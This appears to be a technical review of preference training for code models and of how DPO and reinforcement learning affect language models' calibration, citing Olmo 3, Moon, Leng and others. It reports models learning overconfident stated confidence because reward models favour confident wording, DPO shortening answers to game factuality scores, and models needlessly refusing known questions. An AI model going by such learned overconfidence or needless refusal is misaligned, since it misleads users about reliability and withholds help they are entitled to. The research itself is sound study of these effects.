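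They argue on theoretical grounds that SFT's loss reaches zero only when the chosen program has a probability of 1, while DPO's loss can approach zero with the chosen program still improbable. DPO would therefore leave room to find a better program. But this argument assumes a perfect fit to the training problems, and is little help in predicting performance on new ones. Tasks with a clear standard of correctness also usually have many correct programs, so the model doesn't need to give one of them all the probability.

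They trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 500 APPS problems. The table averages the results over the six models. Each figure is the share of problems for which at least one of five programs passed the tests and met the stated goal. For the last three goals, the program had to beat a reference solution.

| Goal | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
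| Correct | 12.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Free of common style and design faults | 10.8% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Faster | 10.5% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Simpler | 4.8% | 15.1% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Shorter | 8.0% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 12.0% |

The first half of the rule holds here. For all six models, SFT alone solved at least as many problems as SFT followed by DPO, and up to 12 more. On average, the second half holds only for short programs, where the difference is two problems out of 500. For speed, adding DPO gained one or two problems on four models but lost 13 on Magicoder. For simplicity, SFT alone was better on five of the six models.

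For every model, adding DPO raised the share of passing programs that were shorter than the reference. For five models, it also raised the share that were faster. The overall scores didn't improve accordingly because fewer problems had a passing program. This suggests that DPO strengthens the quality it trains for but somewhat reduces correctness.

The training data also favoured SFT. People and three models of 32 to 34 billion parameters wrote the programs, and the small models being trained wrote none. SFT benefits from examples better than the model could produce, while DPO tends to work best when the mistakes in the pairs are the model's own. Yin and colleagues' results may therefore reflect the source of the programs as much as the training objective.

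### Preference training in open pipelines

In larger training runs, by contrast, preference pairs still help after imitation has stopped working. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training OLMo 2 in the same sequence as Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning). Its reinforcement learning stage covered maths and instructions with checkable requirements but not code. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, had a preference stage after SFT and no reinforcement learning.

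*Olmo 3* (2025) reports coding scores after each of the three stages. The Think models write out long reasoning before answering, and the Instruct model answers directly.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | HumanEval+ | 88.2% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | LiveCodeBench | 67.8% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | HumanEval+ | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
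| Olmo 3 Think 32B | LiveCodeBench | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | HumanEval+ | 80.8% | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | LiveCodeBench | 35.4% | 49.6% | 54.7% |

On both benchmarks, DPO produced the larger gain for all three models. On MBPP+, the extended version of MBPP, the changes were small, and reinforcement learning added slightly more than DPO for both Think models.

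The pairs behind the Think results come from 200,000 prompts, about 12% of them on coding. For each prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The procedure doesn't check whether the chosen program works, and relies instead on the gap in ability between the two models. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-32B solves 89.6% of the problems and Qwen3-0.6B solves 34.4%. If their successes were independent, 59% of pairs on such problems would have a correct chosen program and an incorrect rejected one, and fewer than 4% would have the reverse. Most of the rest would be pairs of correct programs.

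The Olmo team also fine-tuned an early 7B model on the chosen answers alone. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 67.0% to 55.1%, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.6%. The team suspects that the chosen answers were weaker than the examples the model had already imitated. The chosen answers could still be useful when paired with much worse ones, because the contrast shows a direction for improvement even when the better answer isn't worth copying.

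This helps explain the disagreement with Yin and colleagues. Their small models could still learn a lot from copying stronger programs, whereas the Olmo model had already learned most of what it could from imitation. How much a model can still learn from good examples seems a better guide than whether the task has a verifiable best answer.

The Olmo team then tested whether reinforcement learning could replace the preference stage. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning straight from SFT, the 7B model scored 70.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 75.1% after DPO alone and 73.4% after DPO followed by the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Across ten benchmarks, the combination averaged 74.1%, DPO alone 72.7%, and reinforcement learning alone 71.9%. These are single runs, but they suggest that the preference stage contributed more to coding performance than reinforcement learning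 did.

### What fresh samples cost and what they buy

DPO takes moderately more time and memory than SFT. On Yin and colleagues' correctness data, DPO took 219 minutes and used 101 gigabytes of memory on average, compared with 122 minutes and 76 gigabytes for SFT.

Reinforcement learning takes far more computing than DPO because the model has to keep generating new answers during training. For the 32B Think model, the Olmo team used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to update the model. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In one typical run, each training step took about 1,000 seconds, 125 of which went to updating the model. The 7B run took about 15 days at first and six after the team improved its software. Generating answers for DPO also takes computing, but developers can do it once and reuse the answers with different settings.

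Reinforcement learning tests programs the model currently writes, so the tests can reject new kinds of broken program as they appear. *Olmo 3* drops the KL penalty that Xu and colleagues considered important to PPO's success, and reports no loss of stability. Testing newly written programs may therefore protect against bad answers more than the penalty does.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't need a stronger model. Part of DPO's gain in Olmo 3 came from Qwen3-32B, which was much better at LiveCodeBench than the 7B model it helped to train. A developer whose model is already the strongest available can't improve it this way, but can still build preference pairs from the model's own tested programs. Reinforcement learning can continue for as long as the problems remain challenging and the tests reliable, but more training doesn't always improve coding. When the Olmo team extended the 32B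 Think run from 750 to 2,300 steps, the LiveCodeBench score went from 83.5% to 83.3%, while scores on maths and instruction following rose by several points or more.

### Coding agents

A coding agent edits files, runs code and reads the results over many steps, and the tests may check only the final state. Using two whole attempts as a preference pair would make the fault much harder to locate. The attempts may diverge early and share little text afterwards, so a single label would cover dozens of good and bad decisions.

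Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty if it relies only on the final result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to assign credit more precisely in *DiDPO* (Diff-in-Diff Policy Optimization), which, despite its name, is a reinforcement learning method that uses no preference pairs. The model makes several attempts at the same task. DiDPO splits the code changes into smaller edits, groups similar edits from different attempts, and compares the reward that followed each edit with its group's average. It adds this difference to the usual comparison between whole attempts.

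Suppose four attempts contain nearly the same edit and three of them succeed. The group's average reward is 0.75, so before rescaling, the edit gets +0.25 in each successful attempt and −0.75 in the failed one, which add up to zero. If the four edits were identical and made in the same context, their effects on the model would largely cancel, so the model learns from this term mainly through the small differences between similar edits. It has to learn whether that kind of edit is a good idea from the comparison between whole attempts.

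Wang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 10% over comparable methods with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Their benchmarks include HumanEval, APPS and contest problems, which the agent solves over several rounds of editing. These tasks are much smaller than maintaining a real software project, where a requested change can involve many files and the available tests may cover only part of it.

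## How preference training changes a model's confidence

The training methods compared so far aim to make a model right more often, but they also change how confident it is. Researchers often find that models are more overconfident after preference training than before. There are two main explanations. One is that the objective sharpens the model's probabilities, so that answers it already favoured become even more likely, which would raise token confidence whatever the answers say. The other is that the preference data, or a reward model trained on them, favour answers that sound sure, which would mainly raise stated confidence. Most of the evidence on both comes from general-knowledge and maths questions, with little from code.

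### Why right-or-wrong labels sharpen probabilities

Suppose a model answers a group of questions, each with two plausible answers, and gives its top answer a probability of 70% every time. The top answer is right on 70% of the questions, so the model is calibrated on them. A developer then builds one preference pair per question, with the right answer chosen and the wrong one rejected, so the model's top answer is the chosen one in 70% of the pairs.

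DPO's loss is lowest when the modelled preference for the favourite is also 70%. But DPO adds this preference to what the reference model already favoured. If $p$ is the favourite's probability before training and $p'$ its probability afterwards, then

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term on the right comes from the reference model and the second from the labels. The labels only confirm that the model's 70% probability was accurate, but DPO uses them to increase the model's preference for the answer.

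| Confidence before training (and accuracy) | After DPO, beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 65% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers would leave the 70% probability unchanged, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

Sharpening helps the model score well. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the other has a 30% chance. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while one that always gives the more likely answer is right 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers therefore also encourages sharpening.

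The formula predicts that preference training should multiply the log-odds by a roughly constant factor without changing their order. However, it describes the minimum of the loss, and real training usually stops well before that. It also assumes that the model learns nothing new about which answers are right.

### Sharper probabilities in four model families

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint from each training stage, which allows a direct test of how preference training changes confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared the stages of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four families, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The first three used DPO for the preference stage, and SmolLM3 used a related method, APO. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions, with the options in four different orders. Its confidence was the probability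 of its preferred option letter divided by the total probability of all four letters.

Between SFT and the preference stage, overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) rose by 0.093 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.084 to 0.101. Accuracy fell by only 0.005, so nearly all of the rise came from higher confidence.

Moon then applied temperature scaling, which replaces each option's probability $p_i$ with

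$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

and chooses the temperature $T$ that best fits the actual results. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so a high fitted temperature means that the original ones were too sharp.

| Family | Overconfidence | Fitted temperature | Change in ECE | Change in ECE after scaling | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.184 → 0.262 | 2.19 → 3.57 | +0.084 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
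| OLMo 2 7B | 0.103 → 0.238 | 1.49 → 2.66 | +0.129 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.189 → 0.252 | 2.13 → 3.12 | +0.062 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.160 → 0.254 | 1.95 → 3.14 | +0.086 | −0.015 | +0.007 |

At these temperatures, when OLMo 2's scaled confidence on a two-option question is 70%, its unscaled confidence is 78% after SFT and 90% after DPO.

Fitting a separate temperature to each checkpoint removes almost all of the difference in ECE. AUROC hardly changes, so the preference stage kept most of the information about which answers were likely to be right and changed the scale of the model's probabilities. A developer with some labelled questions can correct the scale by fitting a single temperature. Someone who sees only the raw probabilities can still use them to rank answers, but not to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

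This matches the prediction of a constant factor, but the factor is much smaller than the formula gives for a low beta. The fitted temperatures rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8, whereas fully minimizing the DPO loss at a beta of 0.1 would raise them by a factor of 11. The difference may be because these developers stopped training early and trained mainly on pairs of whole chat answers, few of which compared the right and wrong options of an exam question.

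Moon writes that Kadavath and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated until a single temperature adjustment corrected them.

Moon's comparison has some limits. The preference stage differs from SFT in both data and objective, so the study can't show that the objective alone caused the rise. Three of the four families also share much of their preference data. And the preference-trained models sometimes put little probability on the four letters, which makes the letters' relative shares less meaningful. But when Moon kept only the questions where the letters had at least half the probability at both stages, the average rise was again 0.093.

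All four model families were already overconfident after SFT, by 0.159 on average. In three of them, reinforcement learning followed DPO and increased overconfidence by another 0.009 to 0.033, much less than DPO had.

### A stated threshold has little effect

Moon tested whether a model whose confidence still ranks its answers well will abstain when it should, if told how sure it must be before answering. The test used short factual questions, with a scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstention earned the threshold $t$, so the model should have answered only when its chance of being right was above $t$.

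Adding a prompt line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. The SFT checkpoints showed the same pattern, so preference training didn't create the problem.

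These decisions didn't use all the information in the models' probabilities. Moon also asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the probability of "true" into an estimated accuracy using labelled examples, and applied the threshold outside the model. With this rule, 46% of the questions got an answer at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

### Training one model in three ways

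Comparing published checkpoints can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tried to separate them by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same questions. Four of the seven tasks asked for a label, such as yes or no, and confidence was that label's share of the probability. For the other three, a set of maths problems and two versions of a trivia quiz, the model answered freely and then judged whether its answer was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data included examples of this self-assessment.

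| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT greatly improved the model's calibration, while GRPO and DPO left most of its miscalibration in place. The averages only partly support the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", because ECE fell with all three methods and AUROC fell only with DPO. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so its probabilities were sharp to begin with.

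Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers to yes-or-no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In the least confident group, the SFT and DPO models were both right 58.1% of the time, but the SFT model's average confidence was 61% and the DPO model's was 97%.

But sharpening doesn't always produce overconfidence. On the trivia quiz without supporting documents, the DPO model's average confidence and accuracy were both about 53%. Its ECE was still 0.172 because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. When a model judges its own answer, sharpening raises confidences above 0.5 and lowers those below it, and these effects can balance in the average. On a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability the model gives to the option it rates most likely, so sharpening can only raise it.

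Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE after DPO to better accuracy, but on the quiz ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy dropped by about a point. DPO had changed the model's self-assessments, making it less likely to endorse answers that were probably wrong.

Extreme confidences also make it hard to control a system with a confidence threshold. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to 31%. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

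The DPO part of the experiment has a serious weakness because the rejected answer for the maths and trivia questions was always an empty string. Such pairs teach the model to write something, which it already did, and don't contrast right answers with wrong ones. On the maths problems, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, the largest drop of any task, but it is hard to know how AUROC would have changed with realistic wrong answers. The label tasks and the self-assessments used wrong labels as rejected answers, so they are a better test of DPO.

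SFT also had an advantage because its self-assessment examples came from the same tasks that Xie and colleagues used for testing. The resulting model's probabilities match observed frequencies only on questions like those in the training data. Moon's SFT checkpoints, trained on general chat data, were clearly overconfident on exam questions.

### Whether a model notices its own mistakes

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used realistic wrong answers. They sampled solutions to school maths problems from Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, paired right solutions with wrong ones, and trained the same model on the pairs with DPO. At test time the model solved each problem and then checked its own answer, ending the check with "pass" or "fail".

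Accuracy on the test problems rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the share of its own errors that the model flagged fell from 67.8% to 44.7%. These percentages come from a test of 350 problems, so the underlying counts are small:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 59 | 47 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 21 |
| Right answers | 291 | 303 |
| Right answers flagged by mistake | 39 | 31 |

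The main result is based on 19 fewer flagged errors. Treating the two sets of errors as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 42 percentage points for the fall, so it is fairly clear that there was a fall, but its size is uncertain.

Part of the drop may also come from a change in which errors remained, rather than a change in confidence. DPO probably removed the easier mistakes, which the model was also more likely to flag. If all 12 of the errors that disappeared had been flagged, 28 of the remaining 47 (60%) would still be flagged with no change in how the model checks for errors. That would explain about a third of the drop.

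The rest is consistent with a general shift towards "pass", since the model flagged fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones after DPO. A shift alone would be a change of scale, like the one in Moon's results. But the flags also became less informative, with the share that were correct falling from 51% to 40%. With so few errors, this drop could be due to chance.

Training the model to check answers didn't fix the problem. In a separate run, Nikazad and Ramanujan used pairs in which the chosen answer gave the correct verdict and the rejected answer gave the wrong one. False alarms fell to 4.3%, but the model flagged only 19 of its 41 errors (46.3%), possibly because "pass" was the correct verdict in more of the pairs than "fail", which would teach the model to approve answers in general.

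### Reward models favour high stated confidence

None of these experiments tested whether the judge prefers a confident tone. Testing that requires changing the confidence while keeping the answer the same. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and made two versions of each. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each version, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The reward model then scored both versions.

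The reward models consistently gave the higher score to the high-confidence copy of an answer, even when the benchmark marks that answer as the worse of a pair and low confidence would have been more appropriate. When the better answer had a low confidence number and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers. Every reward model in the study had this bias, to varying degrees. It was weaker when Leng and colleagues removed the instruction that explained the confidence scale. Models trained with DPO also had the bias, as measured by their implicit reward.

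A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect during training. Suppose a model gives high confidence in half its answers, and the reward model adds 0.1 to the score of a confident answer. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the best policy gives high confidence 88% of the time, because the bias multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. With a penalty of 0.01, it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

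Leng and colleagues also ran a training experiment that nearly isolates this cause. They trained Llama 3-8B with PPO on ordinary prompts, then repeated the run with a request for a confidence score added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Both runs used the same reward model, but only in the second could it reward high confidence scores directly. ECE for stated confidence rose in 9 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.049 across all 12, while average accuracy fell by less than half a point. On a set of science questions answered without written reasoning, AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.505, so stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

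With Mistral 7B, the same change raised or lowered ECE by less than 0.03 on all six benchmarks when the model answered directly. That model was trained with five times the penalty and a fifth of the learning rate, which may explain the smaller effect. Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward so that it favours confidence only when the answer is good.

### Where the bias could come from

The test used trained reward models, so it doesn't show that people rate hedged answers lower. Human judgements are an obvious possible cause of the bias against hedging, because most preference data reflect them directly or through a model trained to imitate them. But the bias could arise even if every judge were fair and accurate.

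Suppose confident answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 50%. If judges always prefer a right answer to a wrong one and are otherwise indifferent, the confident answer wins 40% of comparisons, loses 10% and ties the rest. Splitting the ties evenly raises its win rate to 65%. A reward model that can't check the facts will learn to treat a confident tone as a sign of quality and will reward it even when the answers are otherwise identical, as they were in Leng and colleagues' comparison.

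Human judges can also prefer the hedged answer, as in the earlier pair about South Africa's president, where the more cautious answer was also the correct one. To find out whether people penalise hedging itself, researchers would have to show them the same answer with different amounts of hedging, as Leng and colleagues did with reward models. If people do penalise it, fact-checking the labels more carefully won't remove the bias.

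### Why some studies find little harm

Other results suggest that preference training does little damage to calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked the ECE of token confidence from pretraining onwards on three tasks: predicting the next word of ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia, and answering exam questions. It found that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on instructions worsened its calibration, especially when another model had written the training examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback afterwards helped to maintain calibration and did little further harm.

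In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 9 of 12 comparisons, although they state that it made calibration worse than SFT. Ordinary DPO lowered ECE in 16 of 24 comparisons across two models. However, stated confidence became more concentrated at the top of the scale after preference training.

Part of the explanation is that ECE can fall when accuracy improves, even if the model's confidence stays the same. The table shows results for Llama 3-8B before and after DPO when it reasons before answering. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on it.

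| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 32.6% → 57.7% | 0.647 → 0.416 | 97% → 99% |
| Science questions | 80.3% → 85.8% | 0.170 → 0.113 | 97% → 97% |
| Common sense | 57.9% → 65.9% | 0.329 → 0.262 | 91% → 92% |
| Common misconceptions | 37.8% → 40.9% | 0.526 → 0.519 | 90% → 93% |
| Counting objects | 45.0% → 64.8% | 0.539 → 0.352 | 99% → 100% |
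| Professional exams | 40.7% → 48.3% | 0.509 → 0.429 | 92% → 91% |

ECE improved on every benchmark, even though confidence stayed the same or rose slightly on most of them. The model's confidence was already above 90% almost everywhere, so any gain in accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Moon's multiple-choice test largely avoids this effect because accuracy barely changed.

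The starting point also matters, because stated confidence that is already near the maximum after SFT can't rise much. In Moon's study, the SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 gave at least 90% confidence for 98% or more of their answers to short factual questions. After the preference stage, that share was about one point lower in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and three points lower in OLMo 2, while in SmolLM3 it fell from 45% to 20%. The same training sharpened token confidence in all four families but didn't raise this measure of stated confidence in any of them. A reward bias towards confident wording may have little effect when the training prompts rarely ask for a confidence score, as in the first of Leng and colleagues' two PPO runs.

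The studies also differ in how strongly they trained their models. A short run with a strong KL penalty changes a model less than a full preference stage does. Zhu and colleagues also studied only one small model, from 2023. They and Moon both found that SFT causes some of the damage, but their findings differ on what happens after SFT, possibly because of the preference method, its data or how far the training moved the model from its starting point.

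## Building pairs from honest and overconfident answers

Ordinary preference data can make a model more confident in its wrong answers as a side effect. Developers can also build preference pairs specifically to reward honest confidence, but this is harder than pairing programs. A program that passes good tests is a good answer whichever model wrote it, while the honesty of an answer depends on how reliably the model gets that question right. Suppose developers ask two models when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. One gives the right year, 1932, every time, and the other does so in two out of ten attempts. "I don't know" is a sensible answer from the second model but a needless refusal from the first.

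### Estimating what a model knows

Most methods estimate a model's knowledge by asking it the same question repeatedly. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat for each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and compared them with the reference answers. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, and 45% of the test questions qualified. This standard is strict, since a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

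Labels made for one model don't suit another. Cheng and colleagues used SFT to teach Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse unknown questions. When the labels came from its own answers, it refused 65% of the test questions. When they came from the answers of Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B, which led to more questions being labeled unknown, it refused 78% and 89%, respectively. The share of questions it handled properly, by answering correctly or refusing an unknown question, fell from 75% to 69% and 62%.

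Without reference answers, developers can only measure how well a model's samples agree. As with programs, this doesn't reveal a mistake that the model repeats across samples.

### More and less factual answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs from long answers with different shares of true claims. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims, and an automatic method scored every claim. For any two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher average score became the chosen answer. If one answer has nine true claims out of ten and another has six, DPO trains the model to prefer the first.

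They tried two ways of scoring claims. One used a small model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The other needed no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned the claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers in the largest matching group. This score measures how consistently Llama answers the question, not whether it agrees with the claim. If a biography gives the wrong birth year but Llama gives the right one in 18 of 20 samples, the false claim scores 0.9.

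The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, agreement scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

DPO with Wikipedia scores produced more correct claims and fewer errors. DPO with agreement scores mainly removed errors, along with a few correct claims. The evaluation used the same kind of Wikipedia check as the training, so Tian and colleagues also hired people to check answers from Llama-1-7B. These checkers rated 58% of the claims in its biographies as correct after SFT and 85% after DPO with Wikipedia scores.

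These pairs don't need to contain expressions of doubt, so the model can learn to leave out claims it would probably get wrong while stating its remaining errors as firmly as before.

### How factuality pairs can shorten answers

Leaving out doubtful claims can go too far. Suppose a model could make ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true and ten more that are each 50% likely. An answer with all twenty has 14.5 true claims on average, or 72.5%. An answer with only the safer ten has 9.5 on average, or 95%, and would usually become the chosen answer. An answer with just one of the safer claims would also average 95%.

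In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that DPO exploits this pattern and produces much shorter answers. They therefore required the two answers in a pair to be within about 10% of each other in length and to differ by more than 10 percentage points in their share of supported claims. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automatic checker verified the claims with web searches, and GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

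| Training | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Each SFT example was the most factual of ten samples, chosen without regard to length, which may partly explain why the number of supported claims per answer fell by a quarter. DPO on length-matched pairs reversed that fall, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers. Unlike the DPO pairs, the reward for reinforcement learning also took into account how an answer's overall quality compared with the original model's.

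Matching lengths doesn't stop a model from filling its answers with true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law.

Other methods restrict where the factuality signal applies. *FLAME* (2024) builds separate factuality pairs only for instructions that call for facts. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one, much as some code methods train only on the lines that differ. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses yes-or-no factuality labels to correct ordinary preference pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual.

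### Answering and abstaining

A more direct approach is to include "I don't know" among the answers. For questions the model didn't know, Cheng and colleagues paired a standard refusal, marked as chosen, with a wrong answer, marked as rejected. For questions it knew, they marked a correct answer as chosen and the refusal as rejected. For example, if a model rarely gets the bridge's opening year right, the refusal is chosen over the wrong answer "1930", but if it always gets the year right, the correct answer "1932" is chosen over the refusal.

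They first taught the model the refusal with SFT on half of the questions, then built pairs from the other half. The table shows the results on TriviaQA as shares of all test questions.

| Method | Right answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking the model to admit ignorance | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| SFT on all the questions | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| SFT on half, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

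After SFT alone, the model needlessly refused 19% of the test questions. DPO restored many of the right answers but also removed some justified refusals. Without a small likelihood term added to DPO, the total fell to 66.1% because the model sometimes failed to reproduce the standard refusal.

The total is a poor measure of honesty, because a model that refused every question would score 55%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama-2-7b-chat knew about 25% of the answers by the ten-out-of-ten standard, so a model that refused every question would score 75%. DPO scored 66.5% on this set, and the best of the trained models scored 72.3%.

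The balance between the two kinds of pair affects how often the model refuses. If every pair favoured refusal, nothing in the preference data would discourage the model from refusing everything. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and 60% of their pairs favour refusing. If DPO fully fitted these pairs at a beta of 0.1 and treated all answers alike, the odds of refusing would rise by a factor of $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. A model that had refused half of these questions would then refuse 98%. If 40% of the pairs favoured refusal, it would refuse fewer than 2%. Real training usually stops well before this point, but the example shows how a modest imbalance can make a model generally refuse or generally answer.

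The standard for counting a question as known sets this balance. Cheng and colleagues varied it from one right answer in ten to all ten, using SFT rather than DPO. A stricter standard marked more questions as unknown, and the model refused more often. The total score also rose, partly because refusing then counts as correct for more questions.

They also trained one model on all the standards together, putting a number in each prompt to set how readily it should answer. Users could then make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. Moon's models, which had no such training, barely responded to a stated threshold.

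### The same answer with different confidence

Refusals allow only two levels of confidence. To train on stated confidence, Leng and colleagues turn an ordinary preference pair into four texts by adding a high or a low confidence score to each answer, as in their test of reward models. For the bridge, this gives two new pairs:

- "1932. Confidence: 9" is preferred to "1932. Confidence: 2".
- "1930. Confidence: 1" is preferred to "1930. Confidence: 8".

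Each comparison holds the answer fixed, so a reward model can't improve on these pairs by favouring high confidence in general. Write $y_w^+$ and $y_w^-$ for the chosen answer with high and low confidence, and $y_l^+$ and $y_l^-$ for the rejected answer. With $r$ for the reward model's score, the calibrated reward loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRM}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w^+) - r(y_w^-)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_l^-) - r(y_l^+)\big)$$

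Leng and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model with this loss and used it to train Llama 3-8B with PPO. When the trained model answered without written reasoning, its average ECE over six benchmarks was 0.375, compared with 0.459 when they used the original reward model and the same prompts.

The DPO version, calibrated DPO (CDPO), replaces the reward model's scores with implicit rewards and adds the ordinary DPO loss on the original pair:

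$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRM}}$$

The weight $w$ was 0.5 for Mistral 7B and 1 for Llama 3-8B. Leng and colleagues started from models already trained with DPO. For comparison, they also continued ordinary DPO on the same answers without the confidence scores. The table shows ECE when the models reasoned before answering.

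| Benchmark | Mistral: before | Mistral: more DPO | Mistral: CDPO | Llama: before | Llama: more DPO | Llama: CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.189 | 0.416 | 0.452 | 0.331 |
| Science questions | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Common sense | 0.185 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 0.262 | 0.235 | 0.127 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.325 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.365 |
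| Counting objects | 0.458 | 0.404 | 0.322 | 0.352 | 0.378 | 0.349 |
| Professional exams | 0.495 | 0.368 | 0.292 | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.335 |
| Average | 0.329 | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.258 |

CDPO reduced ECE on every benchmark in the table. For Mistral, however, additional training with ordinary DPO accounts for about 60% of the average reduction, so the confidence pairs explain only part of it. For Llama, the additional training did not change ECE on average. When Mistral answered science questions without reasoning first, CDPO raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.097.

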